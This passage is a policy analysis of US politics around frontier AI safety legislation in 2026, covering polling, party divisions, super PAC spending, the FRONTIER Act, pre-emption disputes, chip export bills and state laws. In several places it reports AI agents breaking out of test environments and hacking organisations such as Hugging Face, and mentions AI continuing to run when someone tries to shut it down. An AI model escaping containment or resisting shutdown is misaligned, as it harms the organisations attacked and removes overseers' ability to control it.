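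Poll respondents also give up nothing by choosing safety over innovation, and support can fall when a question specifies a sacrifice. CNBC asked registered voters whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Overall, 52 per cent wanted a pause and 32 per cent did not, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, only 27 per cent wanted a pause and nearly 55 per cent preferred to let companies continue, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

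Only some Republicans are MAGA supporters, so these figures do not measure the party gap on a pause, though it is probably wider than the gap on safety in general. Those who opposed a pause chose to let companies keep developing AI while Congress works on rules, so they were not rejecting regulation.

None of these questions covered independent audits or licences for developers, which are closer to what a bill might contain. Lundgren and Tallberg tested something more like a bill by asking people to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. Americans preferred rules that put safety first and gave authority to government instead of technology firms. Across the seven countries, left-right ideology made no difference to these choices.

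Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, divide voters somewhat more than AI safety does. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed building them in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). When the researchers asked people why they were opposed, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 per cent mentioned a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A person can object to a data centre because of its water use or noise and have no view on how developers should test their models.

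Voters have not clearly decided which party they trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of early 2026, 33 per cent of registered voters thought neither party would handle AI well, while 20 per cent favoured the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats (Roll Call, *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*). *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that in September many people still trusted neither party, and that 16 per cent named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December. Many voters could therefore still take their position from party leaders, as the students in Cohen's welfare experiment did.

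### The 2026 exit poll

After the November elections, many reports cited an NBC News exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23 per cent answered "crucial" and 33 per cent "major".

They describe the question as covering only data centres, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as covering AI as well. If it covered both, a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of losing control of advanced AI could have given the same answer. The question also measured how much the subject mattered to people, not what they wanted Congress to do.

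The same poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports, from a separate exit poll, that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The issue may have helped Democrats a little. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But some people may have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the party's position on data centres. A separate poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters were less concerned about them than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's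 *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Some Republicans changed position before the vote. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits and still lost. His reversal shows that Republican politicians can move against the industry when voters press them, but the pressure was over data centres, not frontier safety.

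### Members of Congress

Congress has hardly voted on frontier AI, so there is little voting data on how far it divides the parties. In June 2026 NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published the journalist Anusha Mathur's attempt to record the views of as many members as possible. She collected public statements and bills and sorted members into three groups: generally positive towards AI, generally critical, or mixed. She found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. She emailed every member to check her judgement. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, and she revised some of her classifications.

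Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive towards AI and fewer than 15 per cent were critical. Nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 per cent were positive. The gap in the share of critics was about 45 points. The party gaps in the votes on climate, guns and immigration ranged from 69 to 100 points, but members had to vote yes or no, while Mathur's method also allowed a middle position.

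Democrats were less comfortable with their labels than Republicans were. Mathur first classified a dozen more Democrats as critical, which would have put the critical share of the party at roughly two-thirds, but she moved them to the mixed group after their staff objected that "critical" was too simple. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from mixed to positive.

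The survey measures attitudes to AI in general, so it is limited evidence about frontier rules. For instance, Mathur counted Senator Mike Lee's support for faster AI infrastructure permits as a sign of a positive attitude, but a member could want more data centres and also want developers to report dangerous incidents. Members who speak often about AI may also hold stronger views than those who said too little to classify.

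Still, members of both parties told Mathur that the parties had moved apart. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, thought Trump's hands-off approach had since "really set things back in Congress". This fits Lee's finding that parties divide more when the president takes a position, though the industry's closeness to the administration may also have divided them.

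Members of both parties still work together on particular proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a Republican's bill on safety rules for the most capable models, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and in 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately. Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax" (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Later that month the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, urged him to lead international efforts on standards for advanced AI.

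On 19 November three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) lists 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, including the three co-chairs. The caucus plans to develop and endorse bills against the most serious risks and to brief colleagues after AI incidents. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

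The caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, and joining it does not commit members to supporting any particular bill. Two other Republicans signed the September letter, so ten have publicly supported federal action on AI safety in one of these ways. Even if all ten sit in the new House and vote for a bill, Democrats would need about 20 more Republicans to override a veto.

Evidence about state legislators is less direct. A House draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's Democratic sponsors (cited in Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats control all three legislatures, so party seems to affect which states act first. But Republican legislators do not necessarily oppose such laws, since New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act won votes from both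 parties.

### Divisions within the parties

Republican critics of the industry tend to be populists who distrust large technology companies. The best known is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who opened an investigation into OpenAI after its models hacked another company. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley and another Democrat, Chris Murphy, sponsor a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents.

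Other Republicans see regulation as the main threat. Representative Tom McClintock told NOTUS that the less government was involved in AI, the better. Trump argued in September that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

A few Republicans want limited national safety rules but don't share Hawley's hostility to the industry. Jay Obernolte of California, a computer engineer, drafted a broad AI bill with Trahan. It would require large developers to report critical safety incidents but stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Hawley's bills and Obernolte's draft could attract different Republicans, so a single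 bill might not win both groups.

Competition with China only partly divides the parties. Republicans often cite it as a reason to regulate less, while Democrats use it to attack Trump for allowing some chip exports. But Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also wants tighter controls on chips. Another Republican, Blake Moore of Utah, who later joined the safety caucus, complained in January that colleagues kept repeating the need to win the AI race but offered no strategy.

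Democrats disagree mainly about how much to demand. Trahan and Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, are willing to work from Obernolte's text. Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits, so Congress could act quickly on both. He told a conference in September, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

Greg Casar and the independent senator Bernie Sanders want much broader regulation. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. It defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down. Ro Khanna co-sponsors the Act, and Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, builds on it in his own plan. Senators Mark Warner and Maria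 Cantwell have published frameworks that emphasise testing and incident reporting.

A bill could lose votes at either end of the Democratic caucus. Senators who want a pause might reject one that has only limited safeguards and overrides state laws, while those who worry about falling behind China might reject one that includes a pause. If five Democrats oppose a bill, it needs nine Republican senators instead of four to end debate, and sixteen instead of eleven to override a veto.

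Members of both Democratic wings joined the safety caucus alongside Obernolte, so the two wings still talk to each other. Not all Democrats belong to a wing. Some worry about China or fear that the industry will spend money against them, which may explain why a dozen of them did not want to appear as critics in Mathur's survey.

### Campaign money

AI companies and investors have funded campaigns on both sides of the regulation dispute. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

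The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework and opposes rules that it thinks would slow innovation. Its main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* describes their conflict as partly an extension of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

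By CNBC's count to 20 October, Leading the Future spent about $26 million in primaries and $8 million in general elections. Groups favouring stronger safeguards spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million. The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent slightly more overall, about $39 million against $34 million.

Each network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and their advertisements appeal to opposite partisan loyalties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democratic committee had helped the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, while a committee that wanted stricter rules supported his Republican opponent.

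The money is split unevenly between the parties, though. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026), citing a *Newsweek* analysis, reports that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats. AI-sceptical groups spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats. But spending against a Republican does not always help a Democrat. In the Florida district, the committee for stricter rules spent about $740,000 against another Republican in the primary.

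The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him. He lost by 39 per cent to 35. His loss does not show that Democratic voters rejected his AI policy, because many things affect a primary and more of the AI money supported him than opposed him.

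After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The industry's biggest bet, the Republican senator Darline Graham, lost in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

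That claim is too strong. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First's own network also lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere, which is a simpler explanation for both sets of defeats than voters' views on AI rules. Money spent on a losing race can still have an effect. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the super PACs also want to warn other candidates that taking a position on AI could hurt them. If the warning works, members of both parties may avoid the subject.

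### The dispute over bipartisanship

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about whether to keep the issue out of party politics. Some argue that doing so is urgent because, if opposition to safety rules became part of one party's identity, that party could block protection against dangerous systems for as long as it held enough seats. They want advocates to use neutral language, find supporters in both parties and keep some distance from causes that conservatives associate with the left, such as reducing algorithmic bias.

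They want AI policy to follow the example of the ozone layer, where governments treated the danger as a technical problem and industry helped to solve it. They warn against repeating the history of gun control, which they argue specialists and officials dealt with mainly as a question of crime until activists took over the NRA at its 1977 convention and made it a question of rights and identity. To keep AI closer to the ozone case, they suggest expert forums and a confidential database where companies could report incidents.

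Others think this effort will fail. A technology that affects jobs, schools, energy and war is unlikely to stay outside the main party conflict, however advocates describe it. Industry leaders have already allied themselves with Trump, and the left is more used to regulating business. On this view, safety advocates should work with trade unions and help one party develop a serious programme to enact when it governs. If they stay neutral, a movement that cares less about catastrophic risks may write that programme instead. A third group accepts that the left will turn against AI but thinks advocates should focus on conservatives, whose votes will be harder to win.

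Until January 2029, the vote thresholds favour seeking Republican support. Trump can veto any bill, including one passed through reconciliation, so Democrats cannot enact a party programme against his wishes with their votes alone.

The NOTUS figures give a rough idea of how many Republicans might vote for a safety bill. If fewer than 15 per cent of Republicans are critics of AI, there are at most six critics among the 44 Republican senators and 25 among the 173 Republicans in the House. If all of them and every Democrat voted for a bill, it would get up to 62 votes in the Senate and 285 in the House. That would be enough to overcome a filibuster, but five votes short of overriding a veto in each chamber.

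If the Republicans with mixed views joined as well, the totals would rise to about 69 votes in the Senate and 311 in the House, enough to override a veto. These Republicans would therefore decide the outcome, and they are the members a partisan campaign would be most likely to lose. The calculation assumes that members would vote in line with their attitudes and that all Democrats would vote together. It also relies on a survey of the outgoing Congress, and the Republicans who kept their seats in November may be less open to regulation than those who lost.

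The case for a party programme could strengthen after 2029. If Democrats won the presidency and kept Congress, they would no longer need to override a veto. For most bills, they would still need 60 senators or a majority willing to end the filibuster. They could use reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, to fund an agency that tests models or to tax the computers that train them. But rules on audits and incident reporting would probably fail reconciliation's budget test, as a proposal to give immigrants legal status did.

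A law passed by one party can last, as the Affordable Care Act has, but the next government can also repeal it quickly, as happened with Australia's carbon price. AI reporting rules might take effect before a change of government, because a company can start reporting incidents much sooner than a power plant can install carbon capture. But if Democrats ended the filibuster to pass such rules, Republicans could later repeal them by simple majority. That risk weakens the case for refusing a compromise now in the hope of a better law later, because the better law might not last long enough to justify the wait.

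The case for bipartisanship has weaknesses too. A hostile party rarely blocks action for good. Even on guns, some Republicans helped pass a law in 2022 after a 28-year wait, though a wait that long might be disastrous with a technology that changes much faster than guns. The parties can also agree on a bill without passing it, as happened with the privacy bill and the Kids Online Safety Act.

A quiet, technical approach may also be harder now that AI is an election issue. But data centres stirred up the most voters, and Congress can still consider audits and incident reports separately. Even data centres have not divided senators strictly by party. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permit bill that includes protections for electricity customers against data centre costs. Democrats could campaign against data centres while negotiating with Republicans on frontier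 safety. However, Republican voters might then come to see both as one Democratic cause, which would make it harder for members such as Obernolte to support either.

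## What has stopped federal frontier AI bills

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI models, and the main bill on the subject has never come to a vote. Party division explains only part of this, because most attempts ran into a dispute that has split both parties over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Congress has, however, passed a bill on electricity for data centres and may soon limit exports of AI chips.

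### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the provision so that states would have to pause AI regulation to receive certain federal broadband money, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*. The link to spending helped the provision fit the budget rules. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the rest of the bill became law.

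The filibuster did not apply and Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four Republicans could defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a new law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz. She then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the moratorium. Josh Hawley also opposed the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors had written to congressional leaders against it.

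The vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because the provision was going to lose once the compromise collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote does show that almost no senator wanted to go on record in favour. The Democrats had only 47 votes, so it is a strong inference that division among Republicans defeated the moratorium.

### The defence bill and the White House framework

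Republican leaders revived pre-emption in November 2025, with Trump's encouragement, and tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on that plan in early December and said they would look for another place for it. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

Anything attached to a must-pass bill still needs the agreement of the lawmakers who negotiate its final text. The defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats opposed pre-emption. Some Republicans opposed it too, including Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Negotiators worked in private and nobody voted on the proposal, so any judgement about which objections mattered most is an inference.

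On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House's proposal, a set of concepts rather than a bill, covered children, creators, censorship and local communities' say over data centres, and would have overridden most state AI regulation. Democrats objected that it left out labour, education, privacy, transparency, consumers' ability to seek redress and a serious role for the states, according to *Tech* (2026), an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They thought it offered them little in return for the pre-emption of state law that Republicans wanted.

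These demands were specific, which suggests that Democrats objected to the content. But they also had a tactical reason to hold back. Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, made clear that his party should wait until 2027, when it expected more leverage. These reports don't show whether Democrats would have accepted a better offer before the election, because the White House never made one that met their demands.

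A crowded calendar made a deal harder. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described a deal as unlikely in April, when Congress also had to deal with the war in Iran and government funding before the midterms. Lack of time probably wasn't decisive, though, because Congress found time for other legislation that year when enough members agreed on the text.

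### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt at a safety law began as the discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and be audited twice a year. A centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have licensed the auditors. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but would still have let them regulate how people used the finished products.

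Democratic and Republican critics of the draft wanted opposite changes. A House Democratic commission on AI led by Lieu and two colleagues said on the day of release that it could not support the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, opposed the pre-emption of state law, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Many Republicans and companies thought the draft pre-empted too little, because it left state rules on AI products in place. Scalise said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for AI legislation.

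Some state Republicans sided with the Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state laws struck down, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its five original co-sponsors were Trahan, two other Democrats and two Republicans, and the House has held no recorded vote on it, according to PolicyRisk. The bill applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 39 days to do that many.

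The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. They include publishing descriptions of each model, managing its risks, submitting to independent audits and reporting incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its use inside the company, if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain.

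The dispute over state laws continued with Section 9(b), which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that states could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia has criticised a three-year clause in this bill too. He may have been thinking of the June draft, since Broadband Breakfast's accounts of Section 9(b) mention no time limit.

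On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the section to let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. The federal law would override only weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

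The FRONTIER Act never reached a vote, and both camps objected to the pre-emption in the June draft. Pre-emption appears to have been the main obstacle, judging partly by Trahan's decision to rewrite that clause. As with the privacy bill of 2022, sponsors from both parties agreed on federal duties but could not settle what would happen to state laws. The bill also came late in an election year. In early July, lawyers at Covington & Burling had already judged the draft unlikely to advance in its existing form before this Congress ended.

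Lobbying is harder to assess because companies wanted different things. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass safety legislation, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, campaigns for a single national standard. Its economist estimated that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all from tax revenue that he attributed to faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The industry's wish for broad pre-emption may have made agreement harder, but there is no clear evidence that lobbying alone stopped the bill.

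Part of the difficulty is technical. At the panel where Fiefia spoke, Matt Schruers, the trade group's head, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. This is a fair objection, because a requirement to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody has agreed what counts as passing. Opponents can also use the objection to delay a bill.

### The data-centre power bill

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law less than three months after two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill, then passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it on 3 December (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*).

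The Act speeds up federal permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other projects, and limits lawsuits against them. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports a consultancy's estimate cited by the office of Martin Heinrich, one of the Act's Democratic authors. It estimates that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy.

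Despite its name, the bill divided the parties almost as much as the 2013 immigration bill did. In the Senate, only 14 Democrats and one independent joined the Republicans in support, according to KDLL's *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Two Republicans, Hawley and Mike Rounds, voted no. About 96 per cent of voting Republicans and 33 per cent of voting Democrats therefore supported it, a gap of 63 points. In the House, 46 Democrats voted yes and 165 voted no, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, and the gap between the parties was about 73 points.

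The bill passed because a Republican majority needed only a minority of Democrats and offered them something they valued. Some Democrats thought faster permits would help renewable energy most, because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines. Clean-energy companies, fossil-fuel companies and trade unions all supported the bill, while most environmental groups opposed it. Republican leaders prevented votes that Democrats wanted on a series of amendments, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. This may explain some of the 11 votes the bill lost after the procedural vote, although senators often agree to debate a bill they later oppose.

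The Oregon Democrats Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wanted to wait for the next Congress, when their party could demand better terms. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, writes that a bill of this kind was considered less likely to pass under Democratic control. One reason is that House Democratic leaders and most of their members opposed the bill. As the majority, they could have used House rules to keep it off the floor even if 249 representatives still supported it.

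### Chip export controls

Chip controls are close to becoming law. Three chip-control bills have cleared the negotiations over the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and send it to Trump.

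The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar products to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them. The Match Act would extend controls on chipmaking machines after a period of negotiation with allied governments. One provision, since softened, would still let foreign suppliers service restricted machines in China with American permission.

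A year earlier, the Gain AI Act had failed by the same route. It would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove it from the defence bill. Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor, has accused the company of spending $5 million against it. This is the clearest reported case of lobbying defeating a federal AI measure, though the bill concerned exports and not model safety.

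Nvidia had much less influence by late 2026. In October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset who had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. He resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some chips had reached China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in *The Business Times*.

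Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the two parties' leaders in the House, both supported adding chip limits to the defence bill. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. The Huang affair probably accelerated the bills, but this is an inference. Lawmakers had already worked on them for months, and Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

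In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Trump's signature is likely but not certain, since he has vetoed a defence bill before. Before news of Scott's approval, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of chip measures passing at up to 65 per cent.

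### Why these measures gained votes

The president's position is one difference. Trump urged Congress to pass the power bill and broadly shared the aim of keeping the best chips from China, but his administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to National Law Review's analysis of the midterms. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's state bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. Republicans in Congress who support similar requirements therefore risk conflict with a president of their own party.

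The bills also differed in their effect on state law. Export policy is a federal matter, so the chip bills did not threaten rules that California or New York had already passed. The power bill limited some ways to challenge projects, but it let states use the new charges to lower what other customers pay. To back the safety bills, some Democrats would have had to trade existing state protections for a federal law that Trump's officials would enforce.

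Voters and lawmakers could also see what they would gain. Electricity prices had risen 39 per cent in five years, and Democrats could tell constituents that data centres would now pay more. Republicans got faster permits for pipelines and power plants. Chip controls let both parties show that they were tough on China. A safety law would mainly reduce the chance of a future disaster, and few voters would notice if it worked.

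These reasons are inferences from how the measures differ, and two successes are too few to show which reason mattered most. They also don't show that Congress is ready to restrict American developers. The power bill makes it easier to build data centres, which most of the industry wants. The chip bills impose costs on Nvidia, but their limits apply to foreign customers.

### Whether the summer's incidents moved votes

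The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, moved AI safety up lawmakers' agendas. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review.

Semafor reported on 10 September that Cruz, John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were in talks on a safety bill. Thune leads the Senate Republicans, so his support could bring far more votes than that of one sympathetic senator. Semafor's sources attributed the talks largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that self-improving AI could cause human extinction. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged on 28 September that Congress was unlikely to act on the larger dangers before the midterms, and Congress did not act on them before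 then.

The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors in July and 11 by mid-November. This is weak evidence that the incidents increased support, since bills often gain co-sponsors over time and Obernolte introduced this one in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. No member of Congress has had to vote on the bill, so it is unknown whether the incidents changed votes on model safety. It seems safer to infer that they mostly encouraged members who were already worried.

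Alarm about AI could break the deadlock only if the politicians who could block a bill shared it, and Trump, who could veto one, had called fears about AI a hoax. The response to the Nvidia scandal was faster because the chip bills already existed and could be attached to a defence bill due within weeks. Lawmakers who wanted a safety law had not agreed on a text and had no larger bill to attach it to.

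### Prospects in 2027

Democrats will set the agenda in both chambers from January, but they will still need four Republican senators for cloture and eleven to override a veto.

| Provision | Could it win four Republican senators? | Would Trump veto it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and incident reports, overriding state rules on the same subjects | Plausible, if Thune or Cruz agrees | He might sign it to get pre-emption | Inferred |
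| The same duties, with stricter state laws left in force | Harder, but possible | Probably | Obernolte's reluctance is reported; the rest is inferred |
| Liability for hacking by AI agents | Uncertain; Hawley is a sponsor | Probably | Hawley's sponsorship is established; the rest is inferred |
| A pause on advanced AI development | Very unlikely | Almost certainly | Inferred |
| Children's online safety or further chip controls | Likely | Less likely, especially in a larger package | National Law Review gives these the best odds; the rest is inferred |

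A safety bill needs different votes depending on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor for state laws. A bill that overrode state laws and lost 12 Democrats would need 16 Republicans for cloture. If Trump supported it, those 16 votes might be easier to find than 11 Republican votes against his wishes.

In the House, Democratic leaders could refuse to schedule such a bill if it badly divided their party, as Republican leaders did with immigration in 2013. Democrats could get a bill through the House if it set a minimum standard that states could exceed, but it would lack the uniform standard that made new federal duties worth accepting for Republicans. Trahan's rewrite may therefore unite Democrats but make a law less likely before 2029.

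Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests that Congress could break the deadlock by writing the strongest state protections into national law. Butler has not endorsed a ceiling on state rules at that level, but one would take little away from any state at first. It would prevent states from passing stricter rules later, which matters in a field where Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime". An expiry date would limit how long that lasted, and companies would have a common standard in the meantime. Republicans who want the lightest possible rules would probably reject such a ceiling.

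Waiting for 2027 has given Democrats less than Lieu may have hoped. They gained committee chairs, subpoena power and control of the House floor, but not enough votes to override a Trump veto. They have gained leverage on pre-emption, because state laws stay in force if nothing passes, so Republicans and companies that want a national standard have to offer something in return. A National Law Review article suggested that a poor election could lead Republicans to reconsider their resistance to regulation. Republicans did do poorly, but some of the members who might have reconsidered lost their seats.

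The Democrats first have to agree among themselves. Lieu said in June that his commission would propose a framework to Jeffries by the end of the year. Others in the party favour approaches ranging from NIST standards to bank-style federal charters for AI companies. The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Fiefia doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler does not expect one either. Schruers expects some progress but questions how comprehensive it will be. If the sponsors can agree on a short text about audits and incident reports, their best opportunity may be adding it to the next defence bill, which would normally reach its final vote in December 2027.

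## What has been adopted without Congress

AI policy has changed a good deal while Congress has been deadlocked. California, New York and Illinois have imposed binding duties on the largest developers, and presidents have issued, revoked and replaced orders on AI. But federal statutes still place no specific safety duties on frontier developers, and most presidential action binds only federal agencies.

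### What the state laws require

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

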